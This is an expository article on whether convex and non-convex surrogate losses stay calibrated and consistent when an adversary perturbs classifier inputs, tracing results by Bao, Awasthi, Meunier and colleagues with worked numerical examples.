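# Jamal Atif on the consistency and calibration of surrogate losses in adversarial classification

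## Surrogate losses and what changes when an adversary can alter the inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers whose inputs an adversary may alter slightly to cause mistakes. Minimising a classifier's error rate directly is usually too hard, so engineers train it by minimising a surrogate loss, a quantity that is easier to minimise. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) asked whether this still works when an adversary alters the inputs after training. They proved that no convex surrogate of the usual kind (convex functions are bowl-shaped, with no false minima where an optimiser could get stuck) can guarantee the lowest error rate under attack, and they proposed a family of non-convex surrogates that might.

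Jamal Atif, a professor of computer science, wrote the paper with four co-authors. He, Raphaël Ettedgui and Yann Chevaleyre were then at Université Paris-Dauphine's LAMSADE laboratory. Laurent Meunier was at both Dauphine and Meta's AI research group, and Rafael Pinot was at EPFL in Lausanne. IP Paris (2025), a group of French engineering schools that includes École Polytechnique, has since appointed Atif its Vice President for Research and Innovation.

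The group worked on game theory before it turned to surrogate losses. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier err. They modelled the problem as a zero-sum game between a defender, who picks a classifier, and an adversary, who picks the changes. If neither side randomises and the adversary incurs even a small penalty for making changes, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. No deterministic classifier is therefore best against every attack, and a defender who draws one of several classifiers at random can do better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their random mixture kept 55% accuracy under a strong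 attack, compared with 42% for the usual defence.

A year later, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, allowed the adversary to randomise as well. They proved that the lowest error the defender can secure is then the same whichever side commits first. Pinot, Chevaleyre and Atif were co-authors of this paper too. Both papers studied the error rate itself. Meunier and colleagues remarked in passing that its surrogates were "misunderstood" in the adversarial setting, and the 2022 paper addresses that gap.

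### From the error rate to a margin loss

In binary classification, each input x has a label, +1 or −1. The classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. The 0/1 loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average is the error rate.

Minimising that average over a set of training examples is typically NP-hard, as Zhang (2004) pointed out in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently as the problem grows. The step shape of the loss helps illustrate the difficulty. A small change to the classifier's parameters usually flips no predictions, so the error rate stays the same and provides no information about which direction is better.

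A margin loss replaces the step with a function φ of the margin y f(x), the product of the label and the score. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side. Three margin losses appear often in this literature.

| Loss | φ(α) | φ(−2) | φ(0) | φ(2) | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
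| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | no |

Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss and logistic regression minimises the logistic loss. If the score is linear in the parameters, a convex φ makes the whole training problem convex, and efficient methods exist for solving it. The sigmoid loss is closer in shape to the step it replaces, since it levels off at 1 however badly the classifier gets an example wrong. However, it is not convex, so it lacks that computational advantage.

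### Consistency and calibration

None of this shows that a classifier with a low surrogate loss also makes few errors. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) distinguished three reasons why a trained classifier may fall short of the best possible one: the training data are finite, the class of functions is limited, and training minimises φ instead of the 0/1 loss. Consistency concerns only the third. To isolate it, the theory uses the true distribution of the data instead of a sample and lets f be any measurable function, which in practice means any function.

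The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the data distribution. For the surrogate this is

R_φ(f) = E[φ(y f(x))],

and for the 0/1 loss it is the error rate, R(f). A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence of classifiers that drives R_φ to its lowest possible value also drives R to its lowest possible value. The definition speaks of sequences for two reasons. Training proceeds by successive improvements, and some surrogate risks have no minimiser, only classifiers that come closer and closer to a lower limit.

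Consistency is awkward to check directly because it ranges over all distributions. The standard shortcut is to look at a single input. Let η be the probability that this input carries the label +1. A classifier that gives it the score α then incurs, on average, the pointwise risk

C(η, α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α).

The corresponding pointwise error is 1 − η if the classifier predicts +1 and η if it predicts −1. A surrogate is calibrated if driving the pointwise risk to its minimum always drives the pointwise error to its minimum. (In forecasting, calibration refers instead to the accuracy of predicted probabilities.) Bartlett and colleagues give an equivalent condition, which is that whenever η differs from 1/2, restricting the score to the wrong sign must strictly raise the lowest achievable pointwise risk. The condition doesn't apply at η = 1/2, since either label is wrong half the time.

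The logistic loss makes a good worked case. Suppose η = 0.8, so that four in five examples at this input carry the label +1. The pointwise risk is

C(0.8, α) = 0.8 log(1 + e^(−α)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^α).

Its derivative is (0.2 e^α − 0.8)/(1 + e^α), which is zero when e^α = 4. The best score is therefore log 4, about 1.39, and the risk there is about 0.50. This score is positive, so the classifier predicts +1 and is wrong in the unavoidable 20% of cases. Every negative score gives a risk above log 2, about 0.69, so an optimiser that gets the pointwise risk below log 2 must predict the right label.

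At the same input, the pointwise risk of the sigmoid loss falls steadily towards 0.2 as the score grows but never reaches it, so no score minimizes it. But any sequence of scores whose risk approaches 0.2 eventually stays positive, and the sigmoid loss is calibrated too.

### The classical theorem

Calibration is a condition on a single input, while consistency is a condition on whole distributions. In ordinary classification, with all measurable classifiers allowed, a continuous margin loss φ is consistent exactly when it is calibrated. If φ is also convex and differentiable at 0, it is calibrated exactly when φ′(0) is negative. In the 2022 paper, Meunier and colleagues credit the result to Zhang, to Bartlett and colleagues, and to a 2007 article by Ingo Steinwart.

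The slope condition follows from the pointwise risk, which has slope (2η − 1)φ′(0) at α = 0. If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative. Because the risk is convex, every negative score then has higher risk than a score of zero, and some positive scores, which give the right prediction, have lower risk. The same argument holds with the signs reversed when η is below 1/2. The hinge and logistic losses are both convex with a negative slope at zero, so both satisfy the condition.

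A strictly convex, decreasing loss can still fail to identify the more likely label if it is not differentiable at 0. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. Because of the kink at 0, the best score is exactly 0 for any η between 1/3 and 2/3. Scores on either side of 0 can then come arbitrarily close to the minimum expected loss, even at an input where 60% of the examples carry the same label.

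The equivalence itself rests on one fact, that the risk splits into separate pieces:

R_φ(f) = E[C(η(x), f(x))].

The score f(x) affects only the term of the surrogate risk for x. Since f may be any function, choosing the best score at each input separately gives a classifier that minimises the total. If the surrogate risk of a sequence of classifiers tends to its minimum, its excess over that minimum tends to zero. This excess is an average of non-negative pointwise excesses, so the share of the data at inputs where the excess is above any fixed positive threshold must also tend to zero. At the remaining inputs, a calibrated loss ensures that the pointwise classification error is close to its minimum when the threshold is small, so the overall error rate tends to its minimum too.

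Bartlett and colleagues turned the argument into explicit bounds. For the hinge loss, the error rate exceeds its minimum by no more than the hinge risk exceeds its minimum. The bound is looser for the exponential loss e^(−α), which the AdaBoost algorithm minimises. When the surrogate risk is within 0.005 of its minimum, the bound still allows an error rate 0.10 above the minimum.

### The same losses under attack

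An adversary who knows both the classifier and the true label can move each input x to any point x′ within distance ε. Pinot and colleagues give 0.031 per pixel value as a typical ε in work on small photographs such as CIFAR-10, or about 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The adversarial 0/1 loss is 0 if the classifier gives the correct label to every point within distance ε of x, not just x itself, and 1 otherwise. The average of this loss is the adversarial error rate.

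The surrogate changes in the same way. The adversarial surrogate loss is the largest value that φ(y f(x′)) takes over the points x′ in the ball:

φ_ε(x, y, f) = sup φ(y f(x′)), over all x′ within distance ε of x.

For a continuous, decreasing φ, this loss is φ at the smallest margin the adversary can find. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, describe adversarial training, the usual defence, as an attempt to minimise the average of this loss. In practice, a search procedure looks for a damaging x′ near each training example, and the optimiser then adjusts the classifier to do better there. The question of consistency is again whether minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the error rate, but now with the adversarial version of each.

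The classical proof fails at its first step. For example, an input space might contain only two points, a and b, less than ε apart, with half the data at each. At a, 80% of the examples have the label +1; at b, 40% do. Without an adversary, minimizing the logistic loss gives a score of log 4 at a and log(2/3), about −0.41, at b. The classifier then predicts +1 at a and −1 at b, and misclassifies 30% of all examples.

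With the same scores, an adversary who can alter the inputs can place every example labelled +1 at b, where the prediction is −1, and every example labelled −1 at a, where the prediction is +1. The adversarial error rate is then 100%, even though each score was optimal on its own.

Under attack, the two scores must be chosen together, because an example labelled +1 now incurs the loss at the lower score and an example labelled −1 incurs it at the higher, wherever the example started. Any difference between the scores only helps the adversary, so the best choice is a single common score. Since 60% of all examples are labelled +1, that score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The classifier then predicts +1 at both points and errs on 40% of examples, and no other classifier does better against this adversary. The surrogate risk falls from about 1.19 to 0.67.

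The sign of the best score at b has flipped, although the data at b has not changed. The score at b enters the loss of examples that started at a, so the best score at b depends on the data at a. With more points, this dependence can spread from neighbour to neighbour, so the best score at an input can depend on data far outside its own ball.

Minimizing the logistic loss did produce the right classifier in this example, so the failure of the pointwise proof does not by itself show that a surrogate is inconsistent.

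Meunier and colleagues also prove that the lowest pointwise surrogate risk at any single input is the same with an adversary as without one. The classifier can reach it by giving the same score throughout the ball around that input, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the input. Attacks raise the overall risk because the best constant score differs between neighbouring inputs. In the example, the risk at a is lowest when both points score log 4, and the risk at b is lowest when both score −0.41. No function can meet both conditions.

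When an adversary can alter the inputs, calibration concerns the behaviour of f on the whole ball around x instead of a single score. A surrogate is adversarially calibrated if, at every input and for every η, any sequence of functions that drives the pointwise adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the pointwise adversarial error to its minimum. This condition is still necessary for consistency. If a sequence violates it at some input x and some η, the surrogate is inconsistent for the distribution that puts all its data at x, with a share η of the labels equal to +1, because the pointwise risk is then the whole risk.

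One failed test at one input is therefore enough to rule out a surrogate, and the 2022 paper excluded the convex losses this way. A surrogate that passes may still not be consistent, because the proof that calibration is sufficient relied on choosing each score separately, and overlapping balls require a different argument.

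## 2020 and 2021: first results for restricted classes of classifiers, and their correction

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) published the first calibration results under attack in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. The results concerned linear classifiers, for which the problem can be stated without the ball around each input. A second group then found that the paper used a wrong definition of calibration and made a false claim about consistency. In May 2021 Bao and colleagues issued a corrigendum that rewrote the whole paper but kept its central theorem, that no convex margin loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack.

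### Linear models and the band around the boundary

These classifiers compute f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1 and the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. An adversary who moves x by at most ε can change the score by at most ε, and achieves the full change by moving x parallel to w. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when the margin y f(x) is at most ε, so the adversarial 0/1 loss depends on x only through the score f(x).

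When a classifier's score is between −ε and ε, an attack can make the classifier err whichever label the input has. This matters most at inputs where both labels are equally likely (η = 1/2), which the classical condition for calibration leaves out. Under attack, the classifier errs on these inputs every time if its score is in that range, and half the time otherwise.

A calibrated surrogate must therefore have a strictly higher pointwise risk throughout the band than the lowest value it reaches outside. At η = 1/2 the pointwise risk is

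C(1/2, α) = [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2.

If φ is convex, then φ(α) + φ(−α) is convex and symmetric about 0. It therefore has a minimum at α = 0, in the middle of the band, so no convex φ can pass. For the logistic loss, the sum is 1.39 at a score of 0 and 1.63 at a score of 1. The hinge loss fails more mildly, because its sum is 2 at every score from −1 to 1. Within that range, minimising it favours neither scores inside the band nor scores outside it.

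The proof relies on inputs where both labels are equally likely, and the corrigendum added a theorem for data without such inputs. Massart's noise condition requires |2η − 1| to be at least some positive constant ξ at every input, which keeps η away from 1/2. Under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for linear models however small ξ is, because for η above 1/2 its pointwise risk decreases linearly with the score and is lowest at the largest score available. The logistic loss is calibrated only if ξ is above tanh(ε/2), because its best score, log(η/(1 − η)), lies outside the band only when η is far enough from 1/2. At ε = 0.1 this requirement is mild, since η need only stay outside the range from 0.475 to 0.525.

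### Non-convex losses that pass

For data of every kind, Bao and colleagues turned to bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses. They made two further assumptions. The loss must be higher at −α than at α for every α between ε and 1, and the pointwise risk must be quasiconcave for every η, which means that over any interval of scores it is lowest at one of the ends. Such a loss is calibrated for linear models exactly when

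φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α in (ε, 1].

The sum must be higher inside the band than outside it, but with a convex loss it is lower inside. The ordinary sigmoid loss fails because its two terms add up to 1 at every score. Shifting it to the right by any τ above 0 gives 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)), which passes. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the sum falls only from 1.244 at the edge of the band to 1.195 at a score of 1. The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at α = −1 to 0 at α = 1, also fails unshifted but passes for shifts between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

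Bao and colleagues illustrated the difference on artificial two-dimensional data. They generated two round clouds of points and flipped the labels of positive points close to the boundary. The best linear classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of instances within 0.1 of its decision boundary, where an adversary able to move inputs by that distance could change the prediction. The best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% within that distance, although it made fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs.

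They also trained linear models by gradient descent on 500 points from this distribution and on 500 from a clean one with no flipped labels. The ramp and sigmoid losses brought the adversarial error close to its minimum on both datasets. The hinge loss did so only on the clean data, and the logistic loss did so on neither. The clean data do not satisfy Massart's condition either, which suggests some weaker condition is enough for the hinge loss.

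### What the corrigendum changed

Calibration at an input x compares a classifier's pointwise risk with the lowest value that any classifier in the class achieves at that same x. The 2020 definition took the lowest value over all inputs as well as all classifiers in the class. The two definitions agree if any function is allowed, but a linear classifier of unit norm can only give an input at distance r from the origin a score between −r and r. The old definition always compared the band with a score of 1, so its criterion was φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(1) + φ(−1). Under the correct definition, r can be anything up to 1, so the inequality must hold when 1 is replaced by any α greater than ε and up to 1. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021) independently corrected the theorem in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*.

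The ramp loss can pass the 2020 test without always pushing the score out of the band. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, its sum is 1.5 at the edge of the band and 1.25 at a score of 1, which satisfies the test. But the sum stays at 1.5 for all scores up to 0.5, so at an input 0.4 from the origin with η = 1/2, minimising the loss does not push the score out of the band. The corrigendum therefore narrowed the range of shifts permitted for the ramp, which had been 0 to 2, and left the sigmoid's range unchanged.

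The corrigendum's test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, uses the same settings, so the ramp loss in that test is not calibrated under the paper's corrected criterion. In nine tasks of telling a 0 from another digit, the ramp loss had a lower adversarial error than the hinge loss on six and a higher one on two. The sigmoid loss, which is calibrated at this shift, did worse than the hinge loss on seven. Bao and colleagues read the results as favouring non-convex losses, and the ramp loss did beat the logistic loss every time, but the ranking of the losses doesn't match which ones are calibrated.

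### Beyond linear models

Bao and colleagues analysed φ at the input itself, whereas adversarial training uses the adversarial surrogate loss. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed that convex losses are not calibrated in this form either. Their result covers linear models, generalised linear models (which pass w·x through a non-decreasing function and add a constant), neural networks with one or more layers, and the class of all measurable functions.

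For any class that contains the function equal to zero everywhere, the proof again uses η = 1/2. Let m and M be the lowest and highest scores in the ball around x. The pointwise adversarial surrogate risk is then [φ(m) + φ(−M)]/2. By convexity this is at least φ((m − M)/2), which is at least φ(0) because m is no larger than M and φ never increases. The zero function attains φ(0), so it minimises the surrogate risk. But its adversarial 0/1 loss is 1 for both labels, provided that a score of exactly zero counts as an error for either label. Meunier and colleagues disputed this convention in 2022. For linear models the convention makes no difference, because an adversary can push a zero score to either side of zero.

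Awasthi and colleagues suggest that such failures may explain why robustly trained networks are so much less accurate under attack than on unaltered inputs. Their experiments use only linear classifiers in two dimensions, so the explanation is a conjecture for networks.

As an alternative, they proposed the ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)), which is 1 for scores on the wrong side and falls to 0 at margin ρ. For linear models, it is calibrated if and only if ρ > ε, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is still falling at the edge of the band only under that condition. Its adversarial version is calibrated for every class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Such classes include neural networks and the class of all measurable functions.

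The first version of these proofs used uniform calibration, which requires that, for any given tolerance on the adversarial error, a single tolerance on the surrogate risk work at every input and for every η. *A Finer Calibration Analysis* let the second tolerance depend on the input and on η. This condition is easier to satisfy, so proving that convex losses still fail it is a stronger negative result. The positive results also no longer required some of the classifiers' parameters to be unbounded.

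### Calibrated but not consistent

The 2020 paper had inferred consistency from calibration, as the classical theorem allows when f may be any function. For a restricted class H, the corresponding properties are H-calibration and H-consistency, which compare a classifier only with others in H. H-calibration doesn't guarantee H-consistency, even for linear models, where the loss at each input depends only on that input's score. A linear classifier's scores at all inputs are fixed by a single vector w, and the w that suits one region may be wrong for another. Getting from calibration to consistency requires a further property, minimisability, which means roughly that some classifier in H must come as close as desired to the lowest pointwise risk at almost every input at once. The corrigendum therefore withdrew the consistency claim.

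Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for linear models under attack, no continuous margin loss is consistent, and no adversarial surrogate built from a continuous, non-increasing φ is consistent either. In their abstract, they state more broadly that "no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting", but the theorem covers only linear classifiers with unit norm and no constant term. It left open whether some continuous loss is consistent over all measurable classifiers, a question settled in 2023.

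One of their simulations shows the failure clearly. Inputs are distributed uniformly on the unit circle, and the attack radius ε is about 0.71. The label is always +1 on the right half and always −1 in the lower left quarter. In the upper left quarter, it is −1 three times out of four. At this radius, a linear classifier can withstand attack only at inputs within 45 degrees of w or −w, so it is wrong under attack on the other half of the circle whatever w is. If w points up and to the right at 45 degrees, the inputs where it can withstand attack are the upper right and lower left quarters, where the labels are certain, and the adversarial error is exactly 50%.

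Minimising the hinge loss gives an angle of about 8 degrees instead. On this circle the shifted hinge loss is linear over every possible score, so minimising it points w along the average of y·x over all the data. That average includes the half of the circle that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Part of one safe arc then falls in the noisy quarter, and the error rises to 52.6%. The sigmoid and ramp losses, both calibrated at the shifts used, give nearly the same angle and the same error. Awasthi and colleagues estimated the risks from ten million samples, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

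A second simulation, with ε = 0.1, uses data that can be classified with zero adversarial error. The positive inputs lie on a vertical segment that starts on the horizontal axis, 0.109 to the right of the origin, and runs upwards. The negative inputs are their reflection through the origin. A horizontal w achieves zero adversarial error because it gives every input a margin of at least 0.109, which is greater than ε.

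| Loss | Convex? | Calibrated for linear models? | Adversarial error, circle | Adversarial error, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted hinge | yes | no | 52.57% | 7.81% |
| Shifted logistic | yes | no | 52.58% | 7.63% |
| Shifted ramp | no | yes | 52.63% | 7.81% |
| Shifted sigmoid | no | yes | 52.61% | 7.77% |
| max(0.05 − α, 0) | yes | no | – | 1.11% |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | no | yes | – | 0% |
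| Lowest achievable | | | 50.00% | 0% |

On the segments, the first four losses lead to a nearly vertical w. Such a w gives large margins to points high up on the segments. Because these losses keep falling as margins grow, the lower loss at those points outweighs the higher loss at the few points near the horizontal axis that become vulnerable. The ρ-margin loss reaches zero at a margin of 0.109 and stays there. Only the horizontal w gives every input that margin, so minimising this loss leads to the horizontal w.

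### When consistency returns

Awasthi and colleagues turned this contrast into a theorem. An H-calibrated margin loss is H-consistent for a given distribution if two conditions hold:

- the lowest adversarial error within H is zero;
- some classifier in H attains the lowest surrogate risk that any measurable function could attain.

The second condition restores the classical argument. A classifier that does as well as any function must be optimal at almost every input, so the lowest total risk is again the average of the lowest pointwise risks. For linear models, a weaker first condition is enough, namely that some linear classifier has as low an adversarial error as any measurable function. For the adversarial version of the ρ-margin loss, the two conditions guarantee consistency in any class that contains −f whenever it contains f, including multi-layer networks. Even in this case, the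 second condition uses the ordinary surrogate risk, without an adversary.

Calibration is still needed. The convex loss max(0.05 − α, 0) meets both conditions on the segments but leaves an error of 1.11%, because it reaches zero at a margin of 0.05, while the adversary can reduce the margin by 0.1.

The shifted hinge loss fails there for a different reason. Every label on the segments is certain, so Massart's condition holds in its strongest form and the hinge loss is calibrated on this distribution. Minimising it still gives an adversarial error of 7.8%, although zero is possible. The second condition fails because an unrestricted function could bring the hinge risk to zero, but linear classifiers can get it no lower than 0.69.

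## 2022: no convex surrogate is consistent under attack

Meunier and colleagues let f be any measurable function, as in the classical theorem, rather than restricting it to linear models or another limited class. They asked which margin losses are then calibrated and consistent under attack, and largely answered the question for calibration. For consistency, they proved that no convex loss is consistent but obtained only partial results on which losses are.

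### A sequence that defeats convex losses

Their necessary condition concerns inputs where both labels are equally likely. At such an input, the pointwise risk of a score α is

C(1/2, α) = [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2.

If a continuous φ is adversarially calibrated for some ε above 0, then φ is calibrated in the ordinary sense and a score of 0 does not minimise this expression, meaning that φ(0) is greater than the expression's infimum.

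Ordinary calibration is necessary for adversarial calibration because an adversary cannot change the score of a constant function. Any sequence of scores that violates ordinary calibration therefore gives a sequence of constant functions that violates the adversarial version.

To prove the condition on zero, suppose that a score of 0 does minimise the expression, and take an input x with η = 1/2. For each n, define

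f_n(u) = −1/n if u = x, and +1/n for every other u.

The ball around x contains at least one other point, so the adversary can choose between the two scores. If the label is +1, the adversary leaves the input at x, where the score is −1/n. If the label is −1, the adversary moves the input to a neighbour, where the score is +1/n. The margin is −1/n in both cases, so for a non-increasing φ the pointwise adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n). This tends to φ(0) as n grows because φ is continuous. By assumption, φ(0) is the lowest possible risk, so the sequence minimises the surrogate risk.

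But f_n is wrong under attack for both labels, so its adversarial error is 1 for every n. The minimum error is 1/2, which a constant positive score achieves because it is wrong only when the label is −1. The surrogate risk of f_n therefore tends to its minimum while the adversarial error stays at 1, so φ is not calibrated.

For the logistic loss, the minimum surrogate risk is log 2, or 0.6931. The risk of f_n is log(1 + e^0.01), or 0.6982, at n = 100, and about 0.00005 above the minimum at n = 10,000. The adversarial error at this input can still be 100%, however close the surrogate risk is to its minimum.

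For any convex margin loss φ, a score of 0 minimises φ(α) + φ(−α), as in the linear case that Bao and colleagues had treated, so no convex margin loss is adversarially calibrated. The ordinary sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, but they fail too. For both, φ(α) + φ(−α) equals 1 at every score, so every score is a minimiser, including 0. Every score is also a minimiser for any other loss that is a constant plus an odd function.

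Since calibration is necessary for consistency, none of these losses is consistent either. The counterexample is a distribution with all its data at x and half of its labels equal to +1. Frank and Niles-Weed later adapted the example to data spread evenly over a ball of radius R, with ε = 2R, so that the adversary can move any point in the ball to any other.

Their version also shows why consistency has to be defined in terms of sequences. The zero function minimises the surrogate risk, and if a score of 0 counts as a prediction of one particular label, it also minimises the adversarial error. In ordinary classification, checking exact minimisers is enough, provided that infinite scores are allowed. Under attack, that check would miss the problem, because every f_n in the sequence converging to the zero function has the highest possible adversarial error.

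The argument does not depend on using a function that changes sign at a single point, which may look artificial. In an appendix, Meunier and colleagues extend the negative result on calibration to any class H that contains all constant functions and a sequence of functions that tends to zero on some ball while taking both signs there. Linear classifiers w·x + b with no restriction on w or b form such a class. One suitable sequence is f_n(u) = w·(u − x)/n, a linear function that passes through zero at x and becomes flatter as n grows.

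### Scores of exactly zero, and restricted classes

Awasthi and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about calibration over all measurable functions, but their proof used the zero function instead of f_n. It requires a score of exactly 0 to count as an error for both labels. Bao and colleagues also adopted this convention for their adversarial loss, although their ordinary 0/1 loss counts a score of 0 as a prediction of +1.

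Meunier and colleagues objected to the convention that a score of 0 is wrong for both labels, using an example with no adversary. All the data lie at one point on the real line, and half of the labels are +1. For any convex φ, a score of 0 is optimal, so the zero function minimises the surrogate risk. Under the convention, the zero function has an error rate of 1, while any other score achieves 1/2. No convex margin loss would then be consistent even in ordinary classification, which contradicts the classical theorem. They therefore treated 0 as a prediction of +1 and warned that results relying on the convention might be inaccurate.

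The objection weakens the earlier proof, but its conclusion still holds. Under either convention, the lowest achievable adversarial error is 1/2, and the functions f_n have error 1 because they never equal 0. Convex losses therefore fail for every positive ε either way. Without an adversary, only the score at x counts, so f_n is wrong half the time, which is optimal and consistent with the classical theorem.

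The convention for a score of 0 can still change whether a loss is calibrated when the function class H is very small. If H contains only constant functions, the adversary cannot change any score. The logistic loss is then H-calibrated if a score of 0 counts as predicting +1, but not if it counts as an error for both labels.

The two groups also disagreed about whether to study restricted classes at all. Awasthi and colleagues followed Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who had argued in 2013 that H-consistency is the more relevant property for learning. Meunier and colleagues called the study of H-consistency under attack "a bit anticipated", meaning premature. Even without an adversary, they argued, the link between H-calibration and H-consistency is unclear, because the pointwise argument breaks down. They knew of only one paper on H-consistency in ordinary classification, Long and Servedio's,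 and it covered only data that some classifier can label without error. (Awasthi and colleagues had cited a second, by Mingyuan Zhang and Shivani Agarwal.)

Every trained classifier comes from a restricted class, so a guarantee over all measurable functions is an idealisation. But the negative result also holds for any class H that satisfies the condition in the appendix. Placing all the data at the centre of the ball, with half of the labels equal to +1, shows that convex losses are not H-consistent.

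### Losses that pass

The necessary condition is also nearly sufficient. Meunier and colleagues proved that a continuous φ is adversarially calibrated at every ε if it meets four requirements:

- it never increases;
- it is strictly decreasing near 0;
- it is calibrated in the ordinary sense;
- a score of 0 does not minimise φ(α) + φ(−α).

When η differs from 1/2, ordinary calibration ensures that f has the correct sign throughout the ball if its adversarial risk is close enough to the minimum. The adversary can choose a different point for each label, so the adversarial risk is at least the ordinary pointwise risk C(η, f(x′)) at every x′ in the ball. The two risks have the same minimum, so when the adversarial risk is close to it, the ordinary risk at every x′ is too.

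At η = 1/2 either sign is acceptable, provided f has the same sign on the whole ball. Meunier and colleagues argued by contradiction. Suppose functions that take both signs in the ball had risks arbitrarily close to the minimum. Their negative and positive scores would each have to come close to minimising φ(α) + φ(−α), so neither could approach 0. The adversary would then use the negative score against the label +1 and the positive score against −1, and the gap between these scores would keep the risk above its minimum.

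A more direct argument uses the fact that φ never increases. If the lowest score m in the ball is at most 0 and the highest score M is at least 0, then φ(m) and φ(−M) are both at least φ(0). Any function that changes sign in the ball therefore has a risk of at least φ(0). If φ(0) is above the minimum, the risk of such a function cannot approach the minimum.

The table applies this test to six losses at an input with η = 1/2. In every row, the adversarial error of f_n is 1.

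| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest pointwise risk | Risk of f_n at n = 100 | Adversarially calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.698 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5025 | no |
| Ramp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.733 | yes |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

For the shifted sigmoid, the surrogate risk of f_n tends to 0.731, while a constant score of 5 has a risk of 0.508, so the sequence no longer minimises the surrogate risk.

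Meunier and colleagues generalised the shifted sigmoid to a family that they called shifted odd losses. Such a loss has the form

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with τ > 0,

where ψ is a continuous, non-increasing odd function that is strictly decreasing near 0, and λ is a constant large enough to keep φ from being negative. Because ψ is odd, the pointwise risk at η = 1/2 is

λ + [ψ(α − τ) − ψ(α + τ)]/2.

As α grows, ψ(α − τ) and ψ(α + τ) approach the same limit, so the risk approaches λ. Because of the shift, the risk at α = 0 is λ + ψ(−τ), which is strictly greater than λ. Every loss in the family is therefore adversarially calibrated at every ε.

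Bao and colleagues had already used shifted sigmoid and ramp losses for linear models, where only some shifts of the ramp loss work. Over all measurable functions, scores can be as large as needed, and any positive shift works.

The ρ-margin loss, which Awasthi and colleagues had analysed, also belongs to the family, since it is 1/2 plus an odd function shifted right by ρ/2. It is flat for negative scores, so it does not meet the requirement of a strict decrease near 0, but the direct argument works without that requirement.

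### From calibration towards consistency

A loss is inconsistent if it fails for at least one distribution, but it may still be consistent for others, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) points out. Meunier and colleagues showed that every loss calibrated in the ordinary sense, including the hinge and logistic losses, is adversarially consistent on ε-realisable distributions, which are those whose lowest achievable adversarial error is zero.

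The proof begins with a classifier whose adversarial error is close to zero. Replacing its scores with a and −a, where φ(a) is close to the lowest value of φ, brings the adversarial surrogate risk close to that value too. Any classifier with a surrogate risk this low must have nearly the lowest possible loss on almost every example, even at the worst point of the ball around it. By ordinary calibration, its predictions are then correct throughout those balls.

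With the logistic loss, for instance, an example that the adversary can get misclassified has an adversarial loss of at least log 2. If the average adversarial loss is 0.0069, at most 1% of examples can be vulnerable. This bound holds for any distribution, but the average loss can be brought arbitrarily close to zero only if the distribution is ε-realisable.

The two segments on which the hinge loss failed are also ε-realisable. That does not contradict the theorem, since the classifiers there were linear.

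A distribution can have deterministic labels and still not be ε-realisable. Suppose again that the input space contains only two points, a and b, less than ε apart, with half of the data at each. This time, all examples at a are labelled +1 and all those at b are labelled −1. A classifier that scores 1/n at a and −1/n at b makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can make every prediction wrong by moving each example to the other point. The classifier's adversarial logistic risk is log(1 + e^(1/n)), which tends to log 2, the lowest possible value here, as n grows. A classifier that gives both points the same label errs on only half of the examples, even under attack. No input has η = 1/2, but the adversary can make both labels equally likely at one point by moving all the data there.

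For general distributions, Meunier and colleagues used what they called 0/1-like losses. These have the same form as shifted odd losses, but they approach 1 as scores become very negative and 0 as scores become very positive, and τ may be 0. Rescaling turns any shifted odd loss into a 0/1-like loss. The results assume that any two inputs have a midpoint, as in Euclidean space.

They also rely on a theorem that Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog published in 2021. Normally, the adversary sees the classifier before perturbing the inputs. Pydi and Jog proved that the lowest achievable error is the same if the adversary must choose a perturbed data distribution first and the classifier is then chosen in response. A perturbed distribution that maximizes the error of the best classifier is called an optimal attack, and Meunier and colleagues proved that one always exists.

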